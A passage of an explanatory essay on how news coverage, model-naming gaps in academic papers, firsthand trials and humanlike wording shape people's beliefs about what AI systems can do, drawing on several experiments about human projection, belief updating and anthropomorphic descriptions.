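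The phrase "found solutions" caused much of the misunderstanding because it can mean either discovering a proof or locating an existing one. The Decoder faults Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, for using the phrase when he knew what the model had actually done.

Some commentators then understated what GPT-5 had done. It had matched problems to proofs that the person who keeps the list had missed. Such matching is difficult when papers are scattered and use different terms for the same thing. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". The Decoder reported that the mathematician Terence Tao thought at the time that this kind of searching was AI's most immediate use in mathematics, and that progress on hard open problems was limited to isolated examples.

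Tao's assessment was reasonable for October 2025 but went out of date in 2026, when AI proved theorems that had long been open. Weil's claim was false when he wrote it, but a similar claim about a newer model would have been true within about a year. By then, a reader who had taken the episode as proof that AI only copies mathematics would have badly underestimated what AI could do.

### What journalists add

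The Reuters Institute found in 2018 that nearly 60% of British articles on AI were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, and that the coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims, according to Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Later studies of leading newspapers found less hype than that would suggest. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analyzed 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Only a few spoke of revolutions and breakthroughs. More of them described AI as falling short of earlier promises, and 53% mentioned its shortcomings. The tone varied greatly with the people whom the journalist quoted:

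| People quoted | Articles | Mostly about benefits | Mostly about costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

This does not prove that quoting an outside source makes a story more critical, because a report on a product launch will naturally quote the maker and a report on a wrongful arrest may not. But Vicsek and colleagues found that the hype in these articles tended to appear in one or two sentences connected to people from the industry. They also count university researchers who are building the system as having a stake in it. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a guide for language researchers who talk to journalists, names unsustainable expectations as one of three main difficulties and says researchers get little help with it.

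Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to extract the moral of each of 8,924 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were the most likely to carry a cautionary moral, about risk, greed or exploitation, for example. Most of the difference reflected the generally negative tone of North American news. The gap with the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5 after they adjusted for how negative each article was, and North American articles about AI were less often negative (33%) than articles on other subjects from the same outlets (41%). The two models often disagreed about which keywords summed up the morals, so the exact figures depend somewhat on the model.

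Neither study checked whether the articles were right about what AI could do, and a cautious tone doesn't guarantee that they were. An article warning that AI will soon replace every lawyer is negative but may still rest on an inflated belief. Some of the 2021–22 articles described progress as a series of small steps, and the last of them appeared five months before ChatGPT's release. Readers who relied on them would have been poorly prepared for what came next.

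### Old models under a general name

Academic papers can make AI look weaker than it is, simply because research takes time. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models on work in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They placed each tested model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many test results and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. The gap is then another subtraction:

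publication gap = index of the best model available at the time of testing − index of the model tested

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated, and the gap has been growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are one major version and one price tier apart, differ by 7.9 points.

The size of the median gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers examined in full stated when the testing took place, and the dates for the rest had to be estimated. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the overall median. The gap may be smaller in these papers because researchers careful enough to give a date are also more likely to test a recent model, or because the estimated dates for the other papers are too late.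 Either way, the typical paper tested a model that was some distance behind the best.

Testing an older or cheaper model is often sensible, and sometimes it is all that a research budget allows. The trouble comes when the abstract doesn't say so. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and the odds of this have risen by about 23% with each year of publication. They illustrate the consequences with an invented clinical study, which loses something at every step:

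| Step | Claim | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test | GPT-4o mini, with no worked examples, reasoning mode, tools or web search, fails at diagnosis | |
| Abstract | Language models fail at clinical diagnosis | The model and its settings |
| Headline | AI fails at clinical diagnosis | That the test covered only language models |
| Doctor who saw the headline | AI can't diagnose | The date, and that this was one study |

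The doctor's conclusion is a fair reading of the abstract, and nobody in this chain has lied. The settings matter because small losses in performance compound. If nine choices each left a model with 95% of its best performance, and their effects were independent, it would keep 0.95⁹, or 63%. At 90% each, it would keep 39%. This is only an illustration, since Gringras and Salahshoor warn that real settings interact and can offset one another, but few papers give readers enough information to judge the effect. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning was on.

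The audit can't show that any of the papers reached the wrong conclusion, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat the tests with newer models. They stress that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". A weakness of GPT-4o mini may well persist in its successors.

A claim that leaves out the name of the tested model can inflate beliefs just as easily. Suppose a paper tests only GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorer on the exam by Kelly and colleagues, and reports that "AI" almost never gets easy questions wrong. A reader who then relies on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which was much less consistent on that exam, will expect far too much of it.

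Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for authors and want journals and funders to require such disclosure. The health trial suggests starting with the first sentence, where caution survived far better than in a caveat further down. Naming the model there adds little length, since "GPT-4o mini fails at clinical diagnosis" is one word longer than the headline about AI.

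## How do people judge what an AI can do from what they see it do?

Many people form beliefs about AI from a demonstration or a few questions of their own. A doctor who has read that AI can't diagnose, for example, could try a chatbot on a few cases. Seeing a system work firsthand avoids the distortions that build up between a test and a headline, but nobody can try every task, so people have to guess at the rest. A natural guide is how a person would do, since someone who can solve an equation can surely add two fractions. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection: predicting an AI's performance from what is easy or hard for people.

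### One ability behind every answer

Human projection starts from an ordinary theory of human ability. Within a subject such as mathematics, people assume that each solver has a single level of ability, θ, and each task a single level of difficulty, δ. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Designers of school tests assume the same, and one of their standard formulas is:

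chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A solver whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. What turns this theory into projection is the further assumption that difficulty for people carries over to the AI:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, a person assumes that the same tasks are hard for the AI as for people, and at λ = 0, how hard a task is for people doesn't affect their judgment.

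Suppose a user thinks a new system is equally likely to be strong (θ = 2) or weak (θ = 0). By the formula, a strong system gets 98% of easy tasks (δ = −2) and 50% of hard ones (δ = 2) right, while a weak system gets 88% of the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones right. She sees one result and revises her opinion using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

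| What the user sees | Chance that the system is strong | Expected success on another hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 31% |
| Success on a hard task | 81% | 43% |
| Success on an easy task | 53% | 32% |
| Failure on a hard task | 36% | 26% |
| Failure on an easy task | 13% | 17% |

An observer learns almost nothing from a success on an easy task, because a weak system would probably manage it as well as a strong one, but she learns a great deal from a failure, because a strong system almost never fails there. (Dreyfuss and Raux print their formal condition for failures with the inequality reversed, but their prediction matches the table.) These conclusions would be sensible about a student, but they are sensible about an AI only if it has trouble with the same tasks as people.

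### Forecasting ChatGPT's mathematics

To test whether people project human difficulty onto AI even when doing so misleads them, Dreyfuss and Raux needed an AI whose mistakes did not follow human difficulty. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems, ranging from fourth grade to high school, from TIMSS, an international school test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong, with about 41 adults attempting each problem on average. In August 2023, ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, attempted each problem once and scored 82%, against 67% for the adults. Its mistakes were unrelated to human difficulty, as it missed about a fifth of the problems whether nearly all or hardly any of the adults had solved them.

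The researchers then paid 911 people small bonuses for accurate forecasts of whether ChatGPT had solved particular problems. Their forecasts still fell as the problems got harder for humans, from about 90% on the easiest to 65% on the hardest. Another 222 people's forecasts about a randomly chosen person fell about twice as steeply.

The average forecast for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to its actual 82%, but only because errors canceled out. People expected roughly ten points too much on the easiest problems and fifteen too little on the hardest. A poll that asked only for an overall figure would have missed these errors and made the public look well calibrated. The forecasts for ChatGPT closely resembled those that the most optimistic tenth of the other group made about people. Participants seem to have treated ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics.

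In the next part, participants forecast how ChatGPT would do on one very hard problem, learned how it had done on a different problem, and then forecast the first one again. Success on a hard problem raised their forecasts about 13 points more than success on an easy one, going by the fitted trend. Failure on an easy problem lowered them about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts, though the one for failures is modest.

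GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and its 82% doesn't show how well current models do mathematics. But the experiment is evidence about how people reason, and there is no obvious reason for that to have changed since 2023. How much projection misleads people does depend on the AI, because it would do no harm with a system that struggled with the same problems as people.

### Which answers people generalize from

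In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgments using questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then revised the estimate after seeing how the model had answered another question.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of how well it would answer the other. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs where the estimate would change, and used the model to study when it does. People generalize between subjects that seem related. A wrong answer about chemistry makes them doubt the AI on metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom doesn't affect what they expect of its arithmetic.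 Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see ability in mathematics as more closely tied to ability in physics than to ability in literature.

People changed their minds more often after wrong answers than after right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs, the predicted chance that someone would revise their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, a right answer to a basic question about color was unlikely to change expectations for a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. This matches the two easy-task rows of the table.

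This way of generalizing can make a more capable model less accurate in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. After a few tries, a user gives the first model only arithmetic, and it is always right. She concludes that the second can do all mathematics and gives it all three kinds of problem in equal numbers, so it is right only two thirds of the time.

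Real models of the time had gaps like this. Meta's Llama 2 correctly tracked which soccer player ended up in which position after a series of swaps, but failed on an almost identical puzzle. Survey participants who saw the first answer had raised their expectations for the second.

Vafa and colleagues also concluded that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes are costly. They scored eight models, from 0 to 1, on how well each matched what people would expect of it. GPT-4 came first (0.569) for users who rely on an answer when they think it is more likely right than wrong. For users who insist on 99% confidence, it came last, with 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, a far smaller and weaker model. The gap is very small, and the calculation used the small language model's predictions of people's expectations, so the calculus example is a better reason to worry than these scores.

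### Showpieces and silly mistakes

Developers show their systems doing impressive things, such as proving a theorem. A viewer who assumes that all tasks draw on a single ability will conclude that the system can also do everything people find easier, such as reading a chart. That would have been wrong for GPT-3.5, which failed about one in five of the easiest school problems. Demonstrations also show that a system can succeed but give little evidence of how often it does.

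The problem is worse when developers choose which results to show. In the example of the strong and weak systems, one success on a hard task raised the chance that the system was strong from 50% to 81%, which is correct if the viewer saw the system's only try. But if the developer let the system try twenty hard tasks and showed its best result, a weak system would succeed at least once 92% of the time and a strong one practically always, so the chance that the system is strong should rise only to 52%. A selected success is therefore almost no evidence of ability unless the developer also says how many tries it took.

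A silly mistake has the opposite effect. People once shared examples of ChatGPT failing to count the letter "r" in "strawberry", and a viewer who projects will take such a failure as a sign that the system can't be trusted with anything harder. Dreyfuss and Raux tested the effect of such mistakes with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions on ParentData, a website founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey is one of the few chatbots that look up prepared answers. It compares the user's question with a stock of questions that have human-checked answers and shows the answer to the closest match, so when it fails, the user gets good advice on a different question.

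The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones. In the useless answers, one group saw misunderstandings a person might have made, and the other saw stranger ones. For example, when asked which car seat brand to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install the seat, which is a humanlike mistake, or discuss brands of baby food, which is a stranger one. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

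Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the strange misunderstandings, and their trust fell 75% more. At the end, 39% of the group that had seen the strange misunderstandings chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about six people) and 3.3% of the other group (about fifteen) used the chatbot. Because so few people used it, the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in beliefs.

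Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so at least one group's average estimate of its accuracy must have been wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. Dreyfuss and Raux think the strange misunderstandings misled people, because Dewey's software measures the similarity of two questions differently than a person does, and most of its answers were very useful. This is plausible, but a user who asks about a car seat and gets an answer about baby food has some reason to suspect that the matching is poor.

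Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that projection is irrational. A user who knows nothing about how a system works needs some starting point, and learning about every task from scratch would be slow. But human behavior is a better guide to other people than to AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found in a laboratory experiment that people's average predictions were substantially more accurate for other people's choices than for an AI's.

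### Sixty chances to learn

In theory, experience may not quickly correct projection. Suppose a firm has some work that people find easy and some that they find hard, and AI is better than people only at the hard work. A firm that projects fully gives the AI the hard work, sees it do well, concludes that it has more ability than people, and hands over the easy work too. If the firm concludes that the AI has less ability than people, it stops using AI and never sees evidence that could change its mind. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a firm never settles on using AI for only the hard work. In their model, when AI improves over time, the firm adopts it too late and then uses it for too much.

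They tested a version of this with 117 people, who assigned 60 math problems one at a time to a person or an AI and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Half were blue grade-school problems, of which people solved 78%, and half were green high-school problems, of which people solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of each. Participants then chose who should solve ten more problems of each color.

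| Final choice | Expected correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People for blue, AI for green | 14.4 |
| AI for both | 13.2 |
| People for both | 10.1 |
| AI for blue, people for green | 8.9 |

About half of the participants saw an AI called "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and typed out its sample answers like a chatbot. The others saw a "black box", which the instructions described without referring to humans. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for both colors, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best choice, people for blue and AI for green, was more common in the black-box group (73% against 55%).

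The evidence that the black box reduced over-adoption is stronger than the evidence that it improved choices. An earlier sample of 309 people also chose the AI for everything less often when it was a black box, but they did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux found signs that many in that sample had misjudged which color was harder for people, so they labeled the colors by school level for the second sample. The black box also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, though the difference in over-adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Because the two versions differed in several ways, the experiment can't show whether the name, the logo or the wording mattered most.

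Over-adoption here lowered scores by only 1.2 correct answers out of 20, while refusing to use the AI at all would have lowered them by 4.3. More than half of the Morgan group also found the best choice, which nobody who projected fully should have settled on. Most people seem to project only partly, or to learn to stop when they get clear feedback on 60 problems. Few users of a real chatbot get that much feedback.

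### When people see the whole record

A newer experiment found that people were less sensitive to mistakes on easy tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool made one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid money to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

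More errors led to lower bids, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Errors on simple diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI more. They also lowered bids more among participants who rarely read or watch anything about AI, but only when there were five errors, and the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

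The theory of a single ability predicts something close to this result, even though it looks like a failure to replicate. Everyone saw the same ten tasks, so a participant who saw five errors on simple diagrams also saw five successes on complex ones. The successes raise an estimate of ability and the errors lower it. With the school-test formula, the two effects cancel exactly, and only the number of correct answers matters. In the example of the strong and weak systems, a user who sees a system try one easy task and one hard task and fail one of them should put the chance that it is strong at 39%, whichever task it failed.

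Another explanation, from Anthis and colleagues, is that errors clustered at one end of the scale are easy to notice, so people know what to expect from the tool even when the pattern is odd. They compare this to a calculator, which is nothing like a person but doesn't surprise anyone. They propose testing this explanation with errors that follow a less obvious pattern. If either explanation is right, the kind of error would matter less to people who have seen a full set of results than to people who have seen one or two striking examples.

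The bids also fell surprisingly little. A risk-neutral participant who took the tool's record at face value would have bid 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. The actual drop was 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the AI, but people also revise their beliefs about AI slowly.

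### Beliefs that lag behind the evidence

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how quickly people revise their beliefs about an AI's accuracy. Their 240 participants did ten trials of each of three kinds of task with one simulated AI assistant. The researchers scripted it to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. These rates did not describe any real model. On each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

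Bayes' rule says how far each result should move the estimate:

change in belief = (result − current belief) ÷ (n + t)

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and t is the number of results seen so far. n measures how firmly the person held the original belief, expressed as a number of past tries. To estimate n, the researchers asked participants in advance what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one.

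Suppose someone believes that a chatbot gets 80% of tax questions right, as firmly as if he had seen it get 8 out of 10 right. He then watches it answer ten more and get only 4 right. Together that makes 12 right out of 20, so by Bayes' rule he should now believe 60%. Participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies (0.52 of the Bayesian step), which would take him from 80% to about 70%. If the chatbot's true success rate is 40%, he would still overestimate it by 30 points, compared with 20 if he had followed Bayes' rule.

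Slow updating also preserves beliefs that are too low. Someone who starts by expecting a 40% success rate and then sees 8 successes in 10 tries should move to 60% but gets only to about 50%. If the chatbot improved because its developer replaced the model, even 60% is too low, since the formula assumes a constant success rate. A user who knows about the new model should give less weight to the old one's results, but a user who hasn't heard about the change can't make that adjustment.

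The estimate of one half depends on people's answers to hypothetical questions about how they would react, and many of those answers were inconsistent. Biswas and colleagues could use 3,430 updates under the strictest consistency checks, and looser checks lowered the estimate slightly, to 0.47. Ten trials per task are also too few to show whether people eventually catch up.

Slow updating is consistent with the strong reaction to Dewey's strange misunderstandings, because a person can react more to one kind of error than to another and still react too little to both. Dreyfuss and Raux compared reactions to two kinds of error, while Biswas and colleagues compared reactions with a mathematical standard.

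Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next 3 to 4 points higher, even when the first was grammar and the second was planning a trip. Experience must have contributed to this, because the researchers randomized the order of the tasks and the AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted people's starting beliefs about the next. Stable differences between optimists and pessimists could explain part of it too.

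Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. A system that is good at one thing is often good at others, and participants could not have known that the researchers had set the three rates separately. Some carry-over is therefore reasonable when judging an unfamiliar assistant. It becomes a problem when the system's reliability differs widely across tasks in the same chat window, as it did in the experiment.

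Participants who thought the AI was more accurate handed it more tasks, and those who were more confident in their own ability handed it fewer. Initial estimates of the AI's accuracy were about 8 points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of trust in automation. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly also started out more optimistic about the AI.

### Whether the models of 2026 still differ from people

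Projection misleads people only where an AI's strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use well if its performance varies across tasks and users can't see where it is weak. The paper cites a 2023 field experiment, done with much weaker models than today's, in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar.

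The exam by Kelly and colleagues shows fairly clearly that, for recent models, the profiles still differed in November 2026, with images the models' main weakness. Someone who sees such a model solve a difficult equation and then trusts it to count the objects in a photograph is making the mistake that Dreyfuss and Raux describe, though the best models now fail so rarely on a single try that this mistake seldom does harm.

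However, the profiles are not completely different. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) tested models on 200 Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to one word. For example, the surname of a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a word for a lawyer all lead to "advocaat". Three native speakers attempted each puzzle and solved 54% overall. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, solved 88.8% at its highest reasoning setting.

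| Native speakers who solved the puzzle | Number of puzzles | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | 43 | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 95.3% |

Unlike GPT-3.5 on the school problems, this model did worse on the puzzles that people found harder. Its error rate was about six times as high on the puzzles nobody solved as on those everyone solved. People and models both did better when the answer was a common word, which probably explains some of the overlap. A Dutch speaker who projected human difficulty onto the model would therefore guess correctly which puzzles it is more likely to get wrong. But she would probably expect it to fail on nearly all of the 43 puzzles that nobody solved, and it solved almost three quarters of them.

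People can't reliably learn which questions are hard by asking a chatbot. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that language models' estimates of how difficult exam questions are for students differed systematically from the students' results, and that larger models were not reliably better at this. Judging difficulty for students is a separate skill from answering the questions, but the study also found that the models were poor at predicting their own limits. A user who wants to know where a chatbot will fail therefore learns more by checking its answers on the kind of task she has than by asking it.

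## Do humanlike descriptions make people think AI can do more?

Many people read about an AI system before they try it, and what they read often describes it as if it had a mind. A chatbot "thinks" about a question, "understands" a document or "hallucinates" a source. Critics argue that this anthropomorphic language, which gives AI systems human traits, makes readers overestimate AI, because someone who takes such words literally will credit the system with everything that thinking or understanding involves in a person. Dreyfuss and Raux found people making a similar inference from a chatbot's answers, and the critics believe a description alone can prompt it.

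### The complaint about words

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND". He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and warned that a programmer who used one might mislead many people, "most prominently himself". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) extends the criticism to benchmarks that researchers name after the skill they hope to test. A good score on such a benchmark can lead to a headline like "Computers are getting better than humans at reading", though the program has only done well on one set of questions.

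In 2022, Emily Tucker, who directs the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, said she would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" because the public would assume the systems were more capable than they are (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*).

Many models write out intermediate text, which researchers call "reasoning", before answering. According to Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that this name has led even experts to overestimate the models, and they prefer "intermediate computations". Freire and colleagues also want researchers to stop writing that ChatGPT "performs at a human level" on a benchmark, and to write that they observed its outputs reaching a score similar to people's. This change may not help much,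 because a reader who concludes too much from "human level" will probably conclude the same from "similar to people's".

Experiments can test whether the word "understands" changes what readers expect of a model. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* that critics have largely assumed the answer.

### Changing only the words

Inie and colleagues tested the effect of humanlike descriptions with 16 invented products in eight pairs, such as two legal advice systems. One of the researchers, the linguist Emily Bender, is a well-known critic of such language. The team wrote a humanlike and a plain pitch for each product. The humanlike pitches used words for thinking ("knows", "decides"), independent action, biology ("neurons") or conversation. Each of 954 people chose between the two products in all eight pairs, with one product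 always described in humanlike wording and the other in plain wording.

People picked the product with humanlike wording 51.0% of the time when asked which they would trust for themselves, and 50.9% of the time when asked which would give its users more correct or more helpful output. Both results are close enough to 50% that they could be due to chance. The question about output comes closer to measuring expected performance than anything in the later experiments on wording.

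The exceptions seem to depend on the product. When words for thinking described recommendation systems and personal assistants, people chose that wording over the plain one in 56.5% of choices about trust. In a second round, the researchers used those words for tutoring and shopping apps instead, and the figure fell to 49.8%. People still favored humanlike wording for recommendation systems and assistants (55%), though it now used words for independent action. For drones, people preferred the plain wording in the first round and had no clear preference in the second.

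Asking people to choose between two products can also miss small changes in opinion. Many participants distrusted both and picked the one that could do less harm. Someone whose opinion of a drone rose slightly because of the wording would still choose the other drone if it seemed safer.

Hou and colleagues used longer texts and asked about AI in general. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans without a computer science background and gave each of them seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. One version of each set described the system with verbs for human activities and made it the one acting. In the other version, the researchers replaced the verbs or made people the ones acting, and kept the content the same. These are some of the changes in the articles on language models:

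| Humanlike version | Plain version |
|---|---|
| "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do" | "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them" |
| New models "spend more time thinking before they respond" | New models "undergo a more in-depth computational process before generating outputs" |
| Models suddenly "have an epiphany, as if a lightbulb had switched on" | The model's accuracy is low for a long time and then suddenly improves |

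Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers kept the 718 who passed a reading test. The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people will lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. None covered how well current AI systems perform tasks.

The researchers compared the two versions with Bayes factors. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can count as evidence that there is no effect:

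Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the results if wording makes no difference ÷ probability of the results if it makes some difference

For the question about society, the Bayes factor in favor of no effect was 8.2. Someone who had thought it equally likely that wording does or doesn't make a difference would now put the chance that it doesn't at 89%. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favored no effect by more than 3 to 1 for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other.

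This is good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a small one. Hou and colleagues calculated the factors assuming that any difference would typically be up to about half a point on a five-point scale. Under that assumption, 7 of the 13 outcomes for language models alone favored no effect by at least 3 to 1. When they halved the expected difference, only 2 did. No outcome favored an effect by 3 to 1 under either assumption.

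To check that a single reading session could change people's minds, the researchers gave articles about the dangers of AI to another 97 people, bringing the total to 815. These readers' rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. Neither version of the language model articles lowered either rating, and both raised the rating of AI's effect on society by 0.13 points. The alarming articles clearly changed only those two outcomes. For the other eleven, the study did not show that any text could change opinions in one session, so the lack of a difference between the two versions is weaker evidence that wording doesn't matter.

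The outcomes closest to capability were readers' forecasts of whether AI would match human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years. The share expecting AI to match teachers rose from 30% to 34% among readers of the humanlike articles on language models, but did not rise among readers of the plain version. The Bayes factor favored an effect by only 1.6 to 1, and with 13 outcomes, one result like this could easily be chance. But this is the kind of belief the critics worry about, so it deserves a larger test.

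Both versions also kept the terms "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "neural network", so the experiment can't show whether Tucker was right to give up the first two. 89% of the participants had already used a chatbot and had probably read many times that AI "thinks", so a few pages in one style or the other may have had little effect.

### A video about a caring friend

For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues recruited 470 Americans with little knowledge of AI in November 2024 and randomly assigned them to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or none. The videos had mostly the same introduction and conclusion. In the middle, one presented language models as machines and explained how they predict the next word, another presented them as tools and gave tips on using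 them, and the third presented them as companions. The third video's narrator compared talking to a language model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as knowing things, having intentions or feeling tired, on a seven-point scale:

| Type of capacity | After the companion video | Everyone else |
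|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers were also inferring capacities it had not mentioned. The emotional ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale, so the typical viewer still did not believe that AI cares. The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings below those of people who saw no video.

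The ratings of cognitive capacities can't be scored as inflated or deflated, because no test establishes where a language model belongs on a seven-point scale of "knowing things". Participants who watched the companion video also reported less trust in the models' outputs (4.31) than those who watched the tool video (4.77). People can evidently think a system has more of a mind without thinking it is more accurate.

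In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a task in which they answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after seeing a response from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that divers can visit a sunken city and then that diving there is completely banned. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, though its effect on cognitive capacities was weaker among people who had already used Theta's responses.

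The videos made no clear difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The rate ranged from 74% after the tool video to 77% after the companion video. The machine video, however, made people react more strongly to contradictions. Its viewers agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent responses and 57% of its contradictory ones, compared with 85% and 62% for all participants.

Chen and colleagues suggest that describing models as machines may help people stay vigilant. It probably helped participants notice contradictions or take them more seriously. But Theta's contradictory responses were right as often as its consistent ones, so distrusting them would not by itself have led to more correct answers in this experiment. Such distrust could help outside the laboratory if chatbots that contradict themselves are also more often wrong.

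### Why the experiments differ

| Experiment | What differed between groups | What people judged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inie and colleagues | Words in a short product pitch | Which product to trust, and which gives better output | 51% chose the humanlike version |
| Hou and colleagues | Words in seven or eight pages of articles | Blame, control, jobs, safety testing and effect on society | None on 12 of 13 outcomes, unless it was small |
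| Chen and colleagues, ratings | The whole message of a short video | Mental capacities of language models | About half a point of seven for cognitive and emotional capacities |
| Chen and colleagues, Theta | The same videos | Whether to accept an answer | None overall, but lower acceptance of contradictory answers after the machine video |

The results are compatible if people respond mainly to what a text claims about AI and much less to its choice of verbs. The companion video claimed, for example, that models show compassion and are "social and intelligent beings". In this respect it is more like the articles on the dangers of AI than the humanlike articles, whose content matched the plain version. The video also showed the language model as a robot, while the other two videos showed a box.

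That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiments also measured different things. Hou and colleagues did not ask about mental capacities, and readers of "how they think" might well have given higher ratings for thinking if asked. Chen and colleagues had no written version of their videos, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the message from the effects of the pictures and the narrator's voice. Someone could settle this cheaply by giving new readers the articles Hou and colleagues used and the list of 40 capacities.

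Wording may also affect some judgments more than others. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment by Petersen and Almor in which describing AI as an agent or as an instrument changed how people divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. Hou and colleagues asked a similar question and found no such difference. It is unclear why the results differ.

### When the chatbot itself sounds human

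A newspaper's humanlike description of a chatbot, such as "the chatbot feels sad," is different from humanlike behavior by the chatbot itself, such as writing "I feel sad." Much of the worry about humanlike AI concerns the chatbot's behavior, which its developer can change directly. Evidence about descriptions doesn't carry over to behavior, or the reverse. Dreyfuss and Raux's black-box experiment falls between the two because it varied the AI's name, its logo and the way it presented answers all at once.

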